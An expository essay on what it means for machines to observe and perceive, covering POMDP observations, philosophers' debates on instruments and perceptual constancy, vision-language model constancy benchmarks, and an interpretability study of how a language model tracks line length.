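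In a decision model, an observation is a signal that depends on a state of the world hidden from the agent. The standard model of this kind is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule T for how actions change the state, a reward function R, a set Ω of possible observations, and an observation function O. When action a has led to state s′, the agent receives an observation o drawn at random from Ω, with probabilities that depend on s′ and a:

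Pr(o | s′, a) = O(s′, a, o)

The agent never receives s′ itself. It keeps a "belief" b, which is a probability for each state, and updates it after every observation:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

In the best-known example, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a reward is behind the other. Opening the safe door gains 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1. Listening gives the signal "tiger left" or "tiger right", which is correct 85% of the time. If the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, a single "tiger left" raises the probability that it is behind the left door from 0.5 to 0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

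| Signals so far | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Average payoff from opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | −45 |
| left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| left, right | 0.50 | −45 |
| left, left | 0.97 | +6.7 |

After one signal, opening a door loses 6.5 points on average, while listening again loses only 1. Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best long-run policy is to keep listening until one side has two more signals than the other.

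Unlike an ordinary observation, this kind can be false. "She observed that the tiger was on the left" implies that it was. But *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) says that the listening agent makes "the correct observation" with probability 0.85, so the incorrect 15% are observations too. An observation can also carry no information. In the tiger problem, opening a door produces one of the same two signals, each with probability 0.5 whatever the state.

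Kaelbling and colleagues show that the agent can also be very simple and follow the best policy without calculating any probabilities. It only needs to keep a counter, adding one for "left" and subtracting one for "right", and open the opposite door at +2 or −2. The paper describes Ω as the "observations the agent can experience of its world", but nothing in the mathematics depends on experience. The vocabulary has since spread to work on language models. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with these models, uses the same tiger problem with the same probabilities, and its observations are the labels "hear-left" and "hear-right".

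### Neutrinos, moons and microscopes

An instrument detects something when a signal from that thing changes the instrument in a way that people can use to learn about the source. Philosophers disagree about whether detection alone counts as observation.

In 1968, Raymond Davis began an experiment with a tank of chlorine-rich liquid in a South Dakota gold mine. Fusion in the sun's core produces neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. Very occasionally, one of them turned a chlorine atom in the tank into radioactive argon, which Davis's team flushed out and counted. Some physicists called this a direct observation of the sun's core, and Dudley Shapere defended that description in *The Concept of Observation in Science and Philosophy* (1982).

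Shapere's definition, quoted in full in *The epistemological status of the direct and indirect observation distinction* (Ahmed, 2025), supports them. It requires an appropriate receptor and information that reaches it from the source without interference. The receptor need not be a person. Light from the sun's core does not qualify, because a photon takes about 10,000 years to bounce its way to the surface. The physicist Paul Langacker explains in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *The Particle Sleuths* that by then it carries little information about the reactions that produced it, whereas neutrinos "come right out".

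Shapere's definition is hard to apply even to his own example. Davis's tank could not register the direction of a neutrino, so, as Mosterín points out, physicists relied on theory to say that the neutrinos came from the sun. Shapere also counted a change in the neutrinos' type on the way as interference, and physicists have since confirmed that this change happens. *Shapere on Observation* objects that his definition is all or nothing, while his examples are matters of probability.

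For machines, Mosterín's most important objection is that the definition includes too much. Cosmic rays and meteorites bring information to the Earth, but the Earth does not observe their sources. Mosterín would therefore count something as a receptor only if people designed it to be one, with some goal in mind. This excludes the Earth but includes a thermostat and a network that engineers have attached to a camera to find cats.

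Bas van Fraassen takes nearly the opposite view. In a passage that Ahmed quotes, he writes that people can detect things with instruments, but that "observation is perception", and humans can perceive without instruments. He allows that someone who looks at Jupiter's moons through a telescope observes them, because an astronaut could see them from close up with the naked eye. No one can see a paramecium with the naked eye, so someone who looks at one through a microscope sees only an image. Van Fraassen drew this line to support constructive empiricism, the view that accepting a scientific theory requires believing only what it says about observable things, and did not mean it as a test for machines.

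Paul Churchland imagined beings born with electron microscopes attached to their left eyes, and asked whether they could observe viruses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, van Fraassen replied that this depends on whether we accept them as members of our own community of knowers. If we do not, they are merely "reliable indicators" of whatever a human with an electron microscope indicates. Van Fraassen would presumably give the same answer about a camera with a network. His view is therefore of limited use here, because it would exclude the machine before anyone had examined what it does.

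In *Microscopes*, a 1983 chapter, Ian Hacking argues that people do see with microscopes, citing laboratory practice. Electron microscopes show small dots in blood platelets, and Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that the instrument had created them. He mounted slices of platelets on a tiny metal grid with lettered squares, then compared electron images with images from a fluorescence microscope, which works on unrelated physical principles. The dots were in the same places in the same squares, and Skaer knew within five minutes that he had been wrong. Hacking's second argument is that manufacturers draw the grid large and shrink it photographically, and the microscope then shows the letters they drew. Van Fraassen replied that this assumes the shrinking worked, which is the point in dispute.

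Two of Hacking's other points matter more for networks. The first is that people learn to see with a microscope by acting on the specimen, for example by injecting fluid into a cell and watching the needle jerk through the wall. The second is that the image must come from a physical interaction between the specimen and some radiation. If Hacking paints an accurate picture of a cell he studied last week, anyone who looks at it sees the picture and not the cell.

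Neither side's answer settles how far to trust an instrument. Ahmed gives the example of early devices for measuring heat. People first trusted them because their results agreed with touch, and later used them to correct touch.

Ye (2024), in *And Then the Hammer Broke*, contrasts telescopes, which deliver data for an astronomer to interpret, with modern vision networks, which also do the interpreting and give people the result. The contrast is less sharp in practice, because scientific instruments have long done some of the interpreting too. At the Tevatron, a particle accelerator near Chicago, computers chose which of about 250,000 collisions per second to store. There is still a practical difference, because a second astronomer can search a telescope image for signs of a flawed lens but can't search for a network's flaws in this way when its only output is the word "cat".

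### Four machines that receive what they are given

A thermostat observes in the decision-model sense because its reading depends on the room's temperature, which it can't register any other way. It also detects warmth on Shapere's definition. Meeting both definitions doesn't guarantee that it will register a cold room. If sunlight falls on the sensor, the heating stays off, and the thermostat has nothing else to check its reading against.

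Davis's tank is Shapere's model case of observation, though van Fraassen would call it detection. The tank did not measure direction, and the team inferred the neutrino rate from argon that had built up between flushings. Someone who reads that the tank "observed the sun" may wrongly infer that it pointed at the sun, or that it registered each neutrino on arrival.

For an image classifier in training, only the statistical sense clearly applies. Nobody is using the network to detect anything yet, although a person could see cats with the photographs in Hacking's sense, because the photographs carry information from cats through light and a lens. Training is more like calibration, as when a technician puts a thermometer in melting ice to mark zero. After training, a classifier with a live camera does detect cats, if it works. The network could not have looked harder at a blurred picture during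 training, because the researchers' program fixed which pictures it received and at what resolution.

A language model trained only on text is a more complicated case because its data points are themselves reports. They are first-hand evidence of how people write, but evidence about everything else comes through the writers, as the cell in Hacking's painting comes through the painter. Percival Lowell reported canals on Mars from 1894 until his death in 1916, and several astronomers at reputable observatories reported them too. A network trained only on their papers would have no other source of information about Mars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* describes how some philosophers of science chose to study the logic of observation reports instead of the things people observe. A text-only model is limited to reports from the start.

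We therefore cannot infer that such a model is a witness. If ten thousand websites repeat one astronomer's claim, the training set gains ten thousand data points, but only one person has looked at Mars. In use, the model also receives signals in the decision-model sense, since a user's message depends on things hidden from the model, such as what the user wants. Those signals can also be reports.

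### "The network observed a million cats"

Suppose researchers train a network on a million labelled pictures of cats. A statistician can correctly say that they used a million observations, meaning the labelled pictures they fitted the network to. A journalist who shortens this to "the network observed a million cats" turns observation into an act that the network performs on cats. The number may also be wrong, because a million pictures could show fifty thousand cats twenty times each.

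The new sentence also leaves out the people who made the data set. Someone pointed each camera, as Ye says of online videos, and others decided which pictures to keep. Ye reports that the vision researchers Li Fei-Fei and Ranjay Krishna name three aims in building data sets: a large number of pictures, a wide variety of objects and accurate labels. People have to decide how much variety is enough and label the pictures.

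These omissions matter when the system fails. If it misses cats that are walking away, a reader who believes that it observed a million cats will be puzzled, since anyone who had watched that many would have seen many of them leave. "Researchers trained it on a million cat photos" is only a few words longer, and it helps the reader guess the cause, which is that people like to photograph cats' faces.

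### Agents that choose where to look

This criticism applies to networks whose inputs people choose. It applies less to a robot that turns its camera towards a noise, or a software agent that opens a second web page because the first was ambiguous. These systems select their own inputs, which is a large part of what the birdwatcher does.

Selecting inputs is not enough for observing, because attentive watching is done to find something out. The Tevatron's computers selected thousands of collisions. The motorised two-pixel camera that comes to rest on an edge also selects its inputs, but it doesn't use the edge to answer a question.

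The tiger problem illustrates some of this. Listening does not move the tiger and loses the agent a point, so it is only worthwhile because the signal may change which door the agent opens. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in an office building that is unsure which floor it is on, so it looks for a landmark or reads the signs on the wall. Their model does not separate actions that gather information from actions that change the world, since most actions do both. For example, a robot that drives into a wall gets the information that it is in a dead end. Astronomers do make a distinction here. Martin Harwit, whom Mosterín cites, says that an observer only receives what a system gives off naturally, while an experimenter stimulates the system. On this usage, a robot is observing a mug when it walks round it to find the handle, and begins to experiment when it picks the mug up.

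An agent's designer may have done some of the finding out for it. The counter that opens a door at a lead of two behaves perfectly in the original tiger problem, but someone else worked out the number two. If the signals' accuracy fell to 65%, a lead of two would identify the tiger's door with a probability of only 0.78, so the counter would open that door more than one time in five. Kaelbling and colleagues calculate that the best policy is then to wait for a lead of five. An agent that could discover from its results that its signals had become worse, and then listened for longer, would be much more like the birdwatcher, who wipes her binoculars when the heron looks blurred.

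On Shapere's view, such an agent lacks nothing, but its ability to choose doesn't help, because a fixed camera is as good a receptor as one that turns. For van Fraassen, it remains a reliable indicator however cleverly it moves. Acting counts most in its favor on Hacking's account. A robot that prods an object and finds that its camera and touch sensor agree has the kind of evidence that convinced Skaer, although it would still need to tell dust on the lens from a mark on the object. Hacking was writing about people who see with instruments, so applying his account to a robot on its own goes beyond what he claimed.

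Mosterín, following the philosopher Roberto Torretti, says that awareness always accompanies a person's observing, while an instrument can observe without it. Choosing where to point a camera does not show awareness, since a mechanism as simple as the counter can produce a sensible choice. A prior question is whether the robot perceives the mug at all. On Tyler Burge's account, that depends on whether it registers properties such as size as constant while the image changes.

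The inference most likely to cause trouble in practice is that an agent watching something will notice whatever happens there. Mosterín quotes a 1994 warning by the astronomer R. Hills that highly automated systems are likely to miss unexpected features in the data, which might be the key to important discoveries. Today's agents may do better than the systems Hills had in mind, and people concentrating on one task also miss surprising things in plain view. An engineer can test how a particular robot compares by giving it one thing to look for and putting something else in front of the camera.

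## What perceiving requires and how vision models measure up

An amoeba responds to light, but few people would say that it sees. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge argues that there is a sharp break between sensory systems that only register information and those that perceive, even though anatomy and physiology show no such break between the amoeba's sensitivity and human eyesight. Researchers can also apply his proposed test for perception to a machine.

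In *Reply to Block*, Burge (2014) says that a state registers information if some feature of the environment causes it, it correlates with that feature, and correlating is its function. The earliest stages of human vision are like this, and a thermostat's reading seems to be too. Such a state can fail to perform its function, but Burge denies that it can be inaccurate, as a perception can. A perception has the structure of a phrase like "that red ball", in which one part picks out a particular thing and the other attributes a property to it. According to Endre Begby's review of Burge's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge also holds that a perception is accurate only if the thing perceived caused it.

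### A man at two distances

What marks off perception, for Burge, is perceptual constancy, the capacity to represent a property as the same although the stimulation at the sensor changes a great deal. Size constancy is the easiest kind to put into numbers. In a pinhole camera with its sensor 50 millimetres behind the hole,

image height = 50 mm × height of the object ÷ distance

| Object | Height | Distance | Image height |
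|---|---|---|---|
| a man | 1.8 m | 5 m | 18 mm |
| the same man | 1.8 m | 10 m | 9 mm |
| a small child | 0.9 m | 5 m | 9 mm |

A man's image halves in height when his distance doubles, so a distant man's image can be exactly as tall as a nearby child's. A device that outputs only the image's height, such as "9 mm", has registered something about the light, but that output can't distinguish the man from the child. Burge calls this the underdetermination problem, because many different scenes could have produced the same image.

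A system that also has an estimate of the distance can use the formula in reverse to calculate height. With a distance of 10 metres, an image of 9 millimetres gives a height of 1.8 metres, and the answer stays the same wherever the man stands. If the system wrongly takes the distance to be 5 metres, it gets 0.9 metres and is wrong about the man, even though the sensor worked perfectly. People make the same error when they look through the peephole of an Ames room, where the slanting walls look square and someone standing in the far corner therefore looks tiny.

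Nobody does this sum consciously, and Burge doesn't think the visual system contains a statement of the formula either. He says vision operates according to such principles the way the solar system operates according to Kepler's laws. The principles favour the causes most likely in the animal's normal surroundings, which is why unusual surroundings produce illusions.

Frogs have size constancy. In experiments that Adams and Maher describe in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, frogs usually ignored a small spot on the retina if a large, distant object cast it, but responded to a large spot cast by a small object close by. Neuroscientists had earlier thought that a frog tries to eat whatever casts a small, dark, moving spot on its retina, and they called the cells responsible "bug detectors". Constancy is rarely complete, though. Adams and Maher point out that even healthy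 mechanisms often produce a compromise between the object's real size and the size of its image, so it would be unfair to expect perfect constancy from a machine.

The two-pixel function fails a test of this kind. If someone dims the lamp by half, inputs of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.45 and 0.05, and the output drops from 0.8 to 0.4, although the surfaces have not changed.

### Seeing a cat and seeing that it is a cat

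The philosopher Fred Dretske drew a different distinction in *Seeing and Knowing* (1969), between seeing a thing and seeing that something is true of it. A woman who glances at a cat on a dim sofa and mistakes it for a cushion has seen the cat but not that it is a cat. In Dretske's sense, she sees the cat as long as the way it looks to her sets it apart from its surroundings, whatever she believes about it. She sees *that* it is a cat only if it is one, she takes it for one because of how it looks, and it would not look that way under those conditions if it weren't a cat. People can also see that something is true of an object without seeing the object, as when a driver sees from the gauge that the tank is empty.

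An ordinary image classifier fits neither half of Dretske's distinction between seeing a thing and seeing that something is so very well. It outputs "cat" for the whole picture, which resembles seeing that there is a cat, but it need not have separated the cat from its surroundings. Networks sometimes rely on texture or background, and if the output depended on a sofa in the picture, the label was correct but the network did not meet Dretske's condition for seeing that there was a cat. A network that outlines the cat has at least separated it from its surroundings. Whether the cat also "looks some way" to that network is harder to say, because the phrase seems to imply experience.

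Burge would also say that a label is poor evidence of perception, because he thinks vision delivers shapes, colours, textures, motion and possibly a few richer categories such as faces, while the category "piano" mostly comes from later stages. Everyday talk of seeing something *as* a piano doesn't distinguish what vision delivers from this later categorisation. Begby finds Burge's view too restrictive, since it seems to imply that nobody perceives a baseball bat, only a shape and colour from which they reliably form the belief that a bat is there. But even on Begby's broader view, a test of constancy is better evidence about perception than a count of correct labels.

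### Does constancy make the difference?

Adams and Maher set out Burge's reasoning from constancy to perception as an argument with five steps. In slightly different words and order:

1. A constancy mechanism has the function of indicating something beyond the sensor, such as a man's height.
2. Anything with that function can separate what depends on the perceiver from what does not.
3. Separating those is much like separating appearance from reality.
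4. Whatever can separate appearance from reality can be accurate or inaccurate.
5. So the output of a constancy mechanism can be accurate or inaccurate, which is what perception requires.

Adams and Maher reject step 3. A 9-millimetre image is as real as the man who causes it, so a system that responds to his height and not to the image has separated a distant fact from a nearby one, rather than reality from appearance. They compare this with shivering, which has the function of indicating that the body's core temperature has dropped. Shivering misfires when something triggers it in a warm animal, but Burge would not call that a misperception. They ask why a constancy mechanism's misfire should count as one, when the only obvious difference is that its cause is further away. They also argue that it would be strange if people perceived cubes but not spheres just because a cube's image changes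 as they walk round it, while a sphere's outline stays the same.

Another difficulty is that some constancies may require very little computation. White paper reflects about 80% of the light and black ink perhaps 5%. Under a weak lamp the sensor might receive 80 units from the paper and 5 from the ink, and under a strong one 800 and 50, but the ratio is 16 in both cases. A device that divides one number by the other gives the same output when the light changes, but it only registers a relation already present at the sensor. Foster and Nascimento showed in 1994 that ratios of this kind, taken between signals from the eye's colour receptors, could in principle support some colour constancy in humans. If a constancy works this way, it seems to count as registering rather than perceiving under Burge's distinction.

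Burge replies that usefulness and accuracy are separate standards. An animal that too often reacts to predators that aren't there misrepresents its surroundings each time, but fleeing so readily may still help it survive and reproduce. In Burge and Muñoz-Suárez's interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (2014), he says that the job of a perceptual state is "to get something right, not to get something done", whereas shivering, for example, only gets something done. He adds that vision scientists need the concept of accuracy because their theories explain both how people see sizes correctly and why they misjudge them in an Ames room. He considers explanations in terms of information or biological function too unspecific to do this.

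The reply works well against philosophers who reduce accuracy to usefulness, but less well against Adams and Maher, who can accept all of it and still ask why an output that tracks something distant has to be judged for accuracy. Burge's treatment of salmon makes the problem worse. Salmon find their home stream largely by smell, picking out its odour from a constantly shifting mixture. Burge says that this only mimics constancy, partly because the salmon can't smell the source's direction and distance, and that true constancy requires genuine representation. Begby replies that the salmon does extract a stable fact about the world and acts on it as a whole animal. If we have to know that a state is a genuine representation before we can call it a constancy, we can't use constancy to show that the state is a representation.

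Constancy may not be necessary either. Ganson, Bronner and Kerr, in *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*, give the example of seeing distance by comparing the two eyes' images. This solves an underdetermination problem, since each image is flat, but they argue that psychologists do not class it with constancies such as size and shape. Burge does class it as a constancy, and calls it "distance constancy". A robot with two cameras can measure distance the same way, so whether it perceives how far away a wall is may depend on who is right.

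Two further conditions matter more for machines than for frogs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* lists, as one of his marks of perception, that it belongs to an individual and not just to a subsystem. For Burge, an individual is something that eats, navigates or flees, guided by what it perceives. A classifier that runs on a server and returns labels is hard to describe as an individual in this sense, while a robot that steers round furniture is a better candidate. Adams and Maher hold that a standard applies to a system in its own right only if the system can change its behaviour when it falls short. They compare a window that ought to be shut, which someone else has to shut, with a man who tells himself to shut his mouth. A trained network with fixed weights is mostly like the window, because an outside procedure corrected it during training and nothing corrects it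 afterwards. A robot that detected that its grasp had missed the mug, and then revised its estimate of the distance, would meet the condition at least in part.

The constancy test is therefore not a complete test of perception. It is still a good first test, because it separates systems that track objects from systems that track images, and nearly everyone in this dispute agrees that perceivers track objects.

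### Objects that go behind other objects

In *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (2021), the neuroscientists Peters and Kriegeskorte reviewed what vision networks lacked at the time. They accepted that networks labelled objects as well as humans did. But they thought the standard kind, which passes a single image through its layers from input to output, remained "tethered" to that image and had no concept of an object.

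Peters and Kriegeskorte distinguish "stuff" from "things". Stuff is what summary statistics can capture, such as fur or gravel. A thing is an individual that holds together, so that pulling one part brings the rest along. When a golden ball rolls behind a blue box, people go on representing the ball, including its colour and roughly where it should come out. If it comes out a different colour, they may still see one ball that has changed. Experiments also suggest that people fill in the hidden part of a half-covered shape, because a glimpse of it prepares them for the complete shape rather than the visible fragment. A network that processes each video frame separately cannot keep representing a ball that has vanished from the frame. According to Peters and Kriegeskorte, such networks represented things as stuff.

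In Burge's terms, these networks had something like the "red" and "round" of "that red, round ball" but nothing corresponding to "that". The criticism was fair in 2021, but part of it concerns a design that many current systems don't use. A vision-language model that receives several frames in one input can use an early frame when it processes a later one, so its design doesn't prevent it from tracking the hidden ball. A good way to test whether a particular model does so would be to swap the ball for another behind the box and then check which ball the model predicts will come out.

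### Constancy scores in 2025 and 2026

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested 155 models on 236 tasks involving colour, size and shape. The material was mostly photographs and videos, with some images from classic psychology experiments. With outliers removed, the models averaged 72% correct on shape, 59% on colour and 58% on size. Scores ranged from below 20% for small open models to above 90% for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of weights.

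Those scores are for older models. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro both date from 2024, and their makers have since replaced them. Sun and colleagues also give no human scores for comparison, so the results don't show how far 58% on size falls below what people would score on the same pictures.

A more basic problem is that a model can often answer a constancy question from general knowledge. Asked whether a plate seen at an angle is round, it could say yes because plates are round, without using the picture. Sun and colleagues suspect that simple geometric shortcuts explain the high scores on shape. They distinguish functional constancy, which holds up when the physical conditions change, from correlational constancy, which reflects how much similar material was in the training data. They leave open which kind the models have.

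*AppCon-Bench*, published by Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia in November 2026, makes this shortcut much harder to use. It tests the perception of materials, in particular how glossy or metallic a surface is. Its images are computer renderings of single objects on a wooden surface, in 135 materials, ten shapes and six kinds of lighting. In the simplest task, a model or a person saw a reference object and two candidates and had to choose the candidate made of the same material, even though either the shape or the lighting had changed. General knowledge is little help because nobody knows in advance what a particular lumpy sphere is made of.

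The researchers tested 420 people and 12 open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma, LLaVA and InternVL families. Qwen3.8-27B was the best model at matching materials.

| Task | Humans | Qwen3.8-27B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two candidates | 80.2% | 77.0% | 50% |
| … when the lighting changed | 77.3% | 79.9% | 50% |
| … when the shape changed | 83.1% | 74.1% | 50% |
| Three candidates, with extra visual context | 63.7% | 59.5% | 33% |

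Gemma 4 31B scored 75.7% on the task with two candidates, and the older LLaVA-1.6 scored 50%, the same as guessing. On a scale where guessing is 0% and a perfect score is 100%, people scored 60% and Qwen 54%. This gap is small, and there was no gap when the lighting changed. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues did not test the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the results don't show how those would do. They also suggest that the models may have done poorly when the shape changed partly because the shapes were artificial.

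Trials that were hard for people tended to be hard for Qwen too. When only the lighting differed, people reported a difference in gloss between objects with identical surface properties 63% of the time, and the lighting that made surfaces look glossier to people had a similar effect on Qwen's answers. On Burge's account, these similar errors are better evidence of perception than a high score alone, because he expects a perceiver to make systematic errors when the light is misleading.

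Another task showed a pair of objects and asked whether they were of the same material. Gemma 4 31B was right 71% of the time and Qwen 68%, against 63% for people. These scores do not show that the models perceive materials better than people do. Qwen had a strong tendency to answer "same". When the surface properties differed and Qwen had reported a difference in both gloss and metallic look, it still called the materials the same in 39.5% of cases, compared with 14% for people. People seem to judge the material from how the surfaces look, whereas Qwen's answers about material are much less closely tied to its answers about surface appearance.

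The best of these models have partial constancy for materials, close to the human level, so they do more than match patterns of pixels. But Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues warn that similar answers need not come from similar mechanisms. Their test also doesn't cover all of Burge's definition. A rendered sphere doesn't depict any particular object, so people and models could show that they attribute properties well, but not that they single out things in the world. To do that, a model needs a camera pointed at a real object.

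### Whether seeing implies experience

Many readers object to "the network sees the cat" because they think the network has no visual experience, not because of anything to do with constancy. Their objection depends on the assumption that perceiving always involves experience, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about that even for humans.

The best-known evidence against the assumption is blindsight. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described a patient, D.B., who had lost part of his visual cortex to surgery and said that he saw nothing in a large part of his visual field. When they persuaded him to guess, he could point to lights there and tell an X from an O far more often than expected by chance. There is similar evidence from people with normal sight. In *Color Constancy for an Unseen Surface* (2014), Norman, Akins and colleagues flashed a coloured shape and hid it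 from awareness by showing a second shape immediately afterwards. The hidden shape still affected how people responded to the colour of the second one. The two shapes appeared under different lighting, which allowed the researchers to show that the effect depended on a match in surface colour, not in the light that reached the eye. If the participants had no experience of the hidden shape, colour constancy occurred without consciousness.

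The philosopher Ian Phillips doubts that such cases establish unconscious perception. A patient with faint and peculiar experiences may say "I see nothing" out of caution, or because they are not what he would ordinarily call seeing, so his report does not prove that experience is absent. Where experience clearly is absent, Phillips asks why we should say that the *person* perceives, since only some part of the visual system may have processed a signal. Ned Block, who defends unconscious perception, points to experiments in which pictures that people could not report seeing still drew their attention. Phillips answers that involuntary attention to a stimulus does not show that the person perceived it. His objection that the person may not be the one perceiving is especially strong against Burge, who requires perception to belong to the individual.

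Some philosophers go further and hold that only a conscious subject can perceive. Gareth Evans thought that a state carrying information about an object becomes perceptual only in a creature capable of conceptual thought. Burge thinks this view rests on an unstated argument, which he rejects, that perception requires consciousness and consciousness requires thought. A serious drawback of Evans's view is that many animals, and probably infants, would perceive nothing. But someone could hold that perception requires consciousness without requiring thought, in which case a frog might perceive. Dretske's requirement that a thing look some way to the person who sees it is often read like this.

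In *Perception* (2014), Burge treats consciousness and representation as two separate marks of mind, and perception as the most primitive kind of representation. In the interview with Muñoz-Suárez, he says that the felt quality of an experience represents nothing in itself, and compares it to a meaningless sound that acquires a meaning when speakers use it. Two people could both perceive a fire engine as red even if red looks different to each of them. What they perceive it as depends on how they and their ancestors interacted with red things. This removes the main reason for thinking that the felt quality is what makes an experience a perception, though it does not prove that anyone could perceive with no felt quality at all.

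Suppose a robot uses a camera to keep track of a mug and estimate its size, then uses these estimates to pick it up. It judges the size correctly from across the room but sometimes gets it wrong in bad light. If perception doesn't require consciousness, "the robot sees the mug" may be literally true, and engineers can find out by testing how the robot behaves and what its internal states track. If perception does require a conscious subject, those tests can't settle whether the robot sees the mug. Someone would first have to show that the robot has experiences, and a higher score on tests of perceptual constancy would not show that. The robot's own reports of experience would also be weak evidence if it learned language from what humans have written about their experiences.

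The sense of "sees" therefore matters when people ask how we should treat such machines. Many philosophers hold that a being has moral status only if it can have experiences, and some add that these must include pleasure or suffering. On Burge's view, a robot could see everything in the room and feel nothing, so seeing alone would not give it moral status. Seeing would imply that the robot has experiences only if perceiving requires a conscious subject, and in that case nobody could establish that it sees without first settling whether it is conscious. Showing that the robot does not see would not settle its moral status either, since it might have other experiences, as people blind from birth do.

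## A language model that tracks line length, described as perception

Researchers at Anthropic have also used "perceive" for a language model that received no images. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, decides when to start a new line. Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width, so a model that predicts the next token in these documents must also predict the line breaks. A person writing a birthday card can see the edge of the card coming, but Haiku receives only a list of integers, one per token, which do not state how many characters a token has or where the line must end.

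In the paper's main example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. The word "aluminum" and the space before it would bring the line to 51, so Haiku starts a new one. With atomic number 50 instead of 13, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to only 46, so Haiku writes it on the same line. The researchers also rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks correctly with high probability at every width.

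### From tokens to a line break

Suppose 44 characters of a 50-character line are used. A five-letter word and the space before it fit exactly in the remaining six. An eight-letter word needs nine, so it goes on the next line. A programmer would write this rule as "start a new line if used + 1 + length of the next word > width". Haiku computes something close to this rule, but it represents the quantities as positions in representation space.

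Gurnee and colleagues looked for the count of characters used by averaging the model's activations at each count from 1 to 150. The 150 average points lie along a twisting curve, a little like a stretched spring, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among them. Each count has a place on this curve, with 45 close to 44. The position is still approximate after two layers. A formula the researchers fitted to read the count from the activations was typically off by about five characters.

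The model estimates the count rather than adding up letters one at a time, so the count is approximate. Attention heads do most of the counting. These are parts of a layer that weight the earlier tokens and mix in information from those with the most weight. For roughly the first four tokens of a line, one head in the first layer puts all its weight on the last line break, and its output pushes the count towards 5 to 20 characters. When the head no longer puts any weight on the line break, about eight tokens must have passed, so its output pushes the count towards 40, with a correction if the recent tokens were unusually long or short. Other heads apply similar rules over other ranges, and the model adds their outputs together.

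The model represents the line width on a separate, similar curve, which it computes at the line-break tokens by counting the characters since the previous break. A single line only narrows the width to a range. If a line has 47 characters and the next one starts with a six-letter word, the limit must be at least 47 and less than 54, since the line, a space and the word would have taken 54 characters and did not fit. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how Haiku combines several earlier lines. It might use the longest one, or an average that favours recent ones.

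Other attention heads compare the count with the width. In a simplified version, each number of characters is a point on a circle, at 6° per character, so 44 is at 264° and 50 is at 300°. A head can rotate the count by a fixed angle and then measure how closely it lines up with the width by taking the cosine of the angle between them. If the head rotates the count by 36°, or six characters, 44 lands on 50 and the cosine is 1.

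| Characters used | Characters left | Head that rotates by 36° | Head that does not rotate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 0.10 | −0.50 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 44 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 48 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The first head's output is the same with 10 characters left as with 2, but the second head's output differs. The same rotation would work for a line of 40 characters, because only the difference between the two angles matters. A circle like this repeats every 60 characters, so 10 and 70 would fall at the same point, which is one reason to use a curve with more dimensions.

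Haiku's attention heads do much the same thing on the real curves. One head produces similar outputs when 5 or 17 characters are left on the line, and other heads with different offsets resolve the ambiguity. If the count and the width were each a single number, a head could only multiply them, and a product such as 44 × 50 doesn't show that the count is near the limit.

Towards the end of the network, the room left and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions, like the axes of a graph, so a straight boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. In the example with six characters left, the five-letter word falls just on the side that fits, and the eight-letter word falls on the other. The researchers found features that become active when the next word is too long and make a line break more likely, and others that become active when it barely fits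 and make a break less likely. On real text, the straight boundary scored 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Some of the shortfall comes from Haiku's uncertainty about the next word.

### Whether the model uses the curve

Activations can carry information that later layers don't use, so finding the curve did not show that the model used it. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues erased the dimensions containing the curve from an early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where a line break came next and hardly changed elsewhere. They then left the "aluminum" text as it was, but replaced the average activations for 42 characters with those for other counts. Altering six dimensions was enough to change whether Haiku started a new line. Replacing the estimate of the room left on the line also changed its prediction.

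One commenter on the paper said a biologist would want more than one data point, and other researchers have since supplied some. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found similar curves in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, but did not include interventions. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) erased the three dimensions that held the count in a Llama model with 8 billion weights. This sharply increased the model's errors, while erasing three random dimensions had little or no effect.

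In a further experiment, Todd and colleagues trained the Llama model to make its curve match an ideal spring shape, without ever correcting its line breaks. Its average error in placing line breaks fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. But when they copied only the reshaped curve into the original model, the error fell to just 12.9, so the training must have improved something else as well. At least in Llama, the curve is necessary for good line breaks, but it is not the whole mechanism.

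### Rats, walls and at-signs

Gurnee and colleagues compare parts of this mechanism with cells in animal brains. They used a separate program to break Haiku's activations into features and found ten that track the character count. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. *What do grid cells contribute to place cell firing?* explains that a place cell in a rodent's brain is likewise active mainly in one area of a given environment. Haiku also has features that respond at particular distances from the end of the line. These resemble boundary vector cells, which *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance* describes as firing at specific distances and directions from a boundary.

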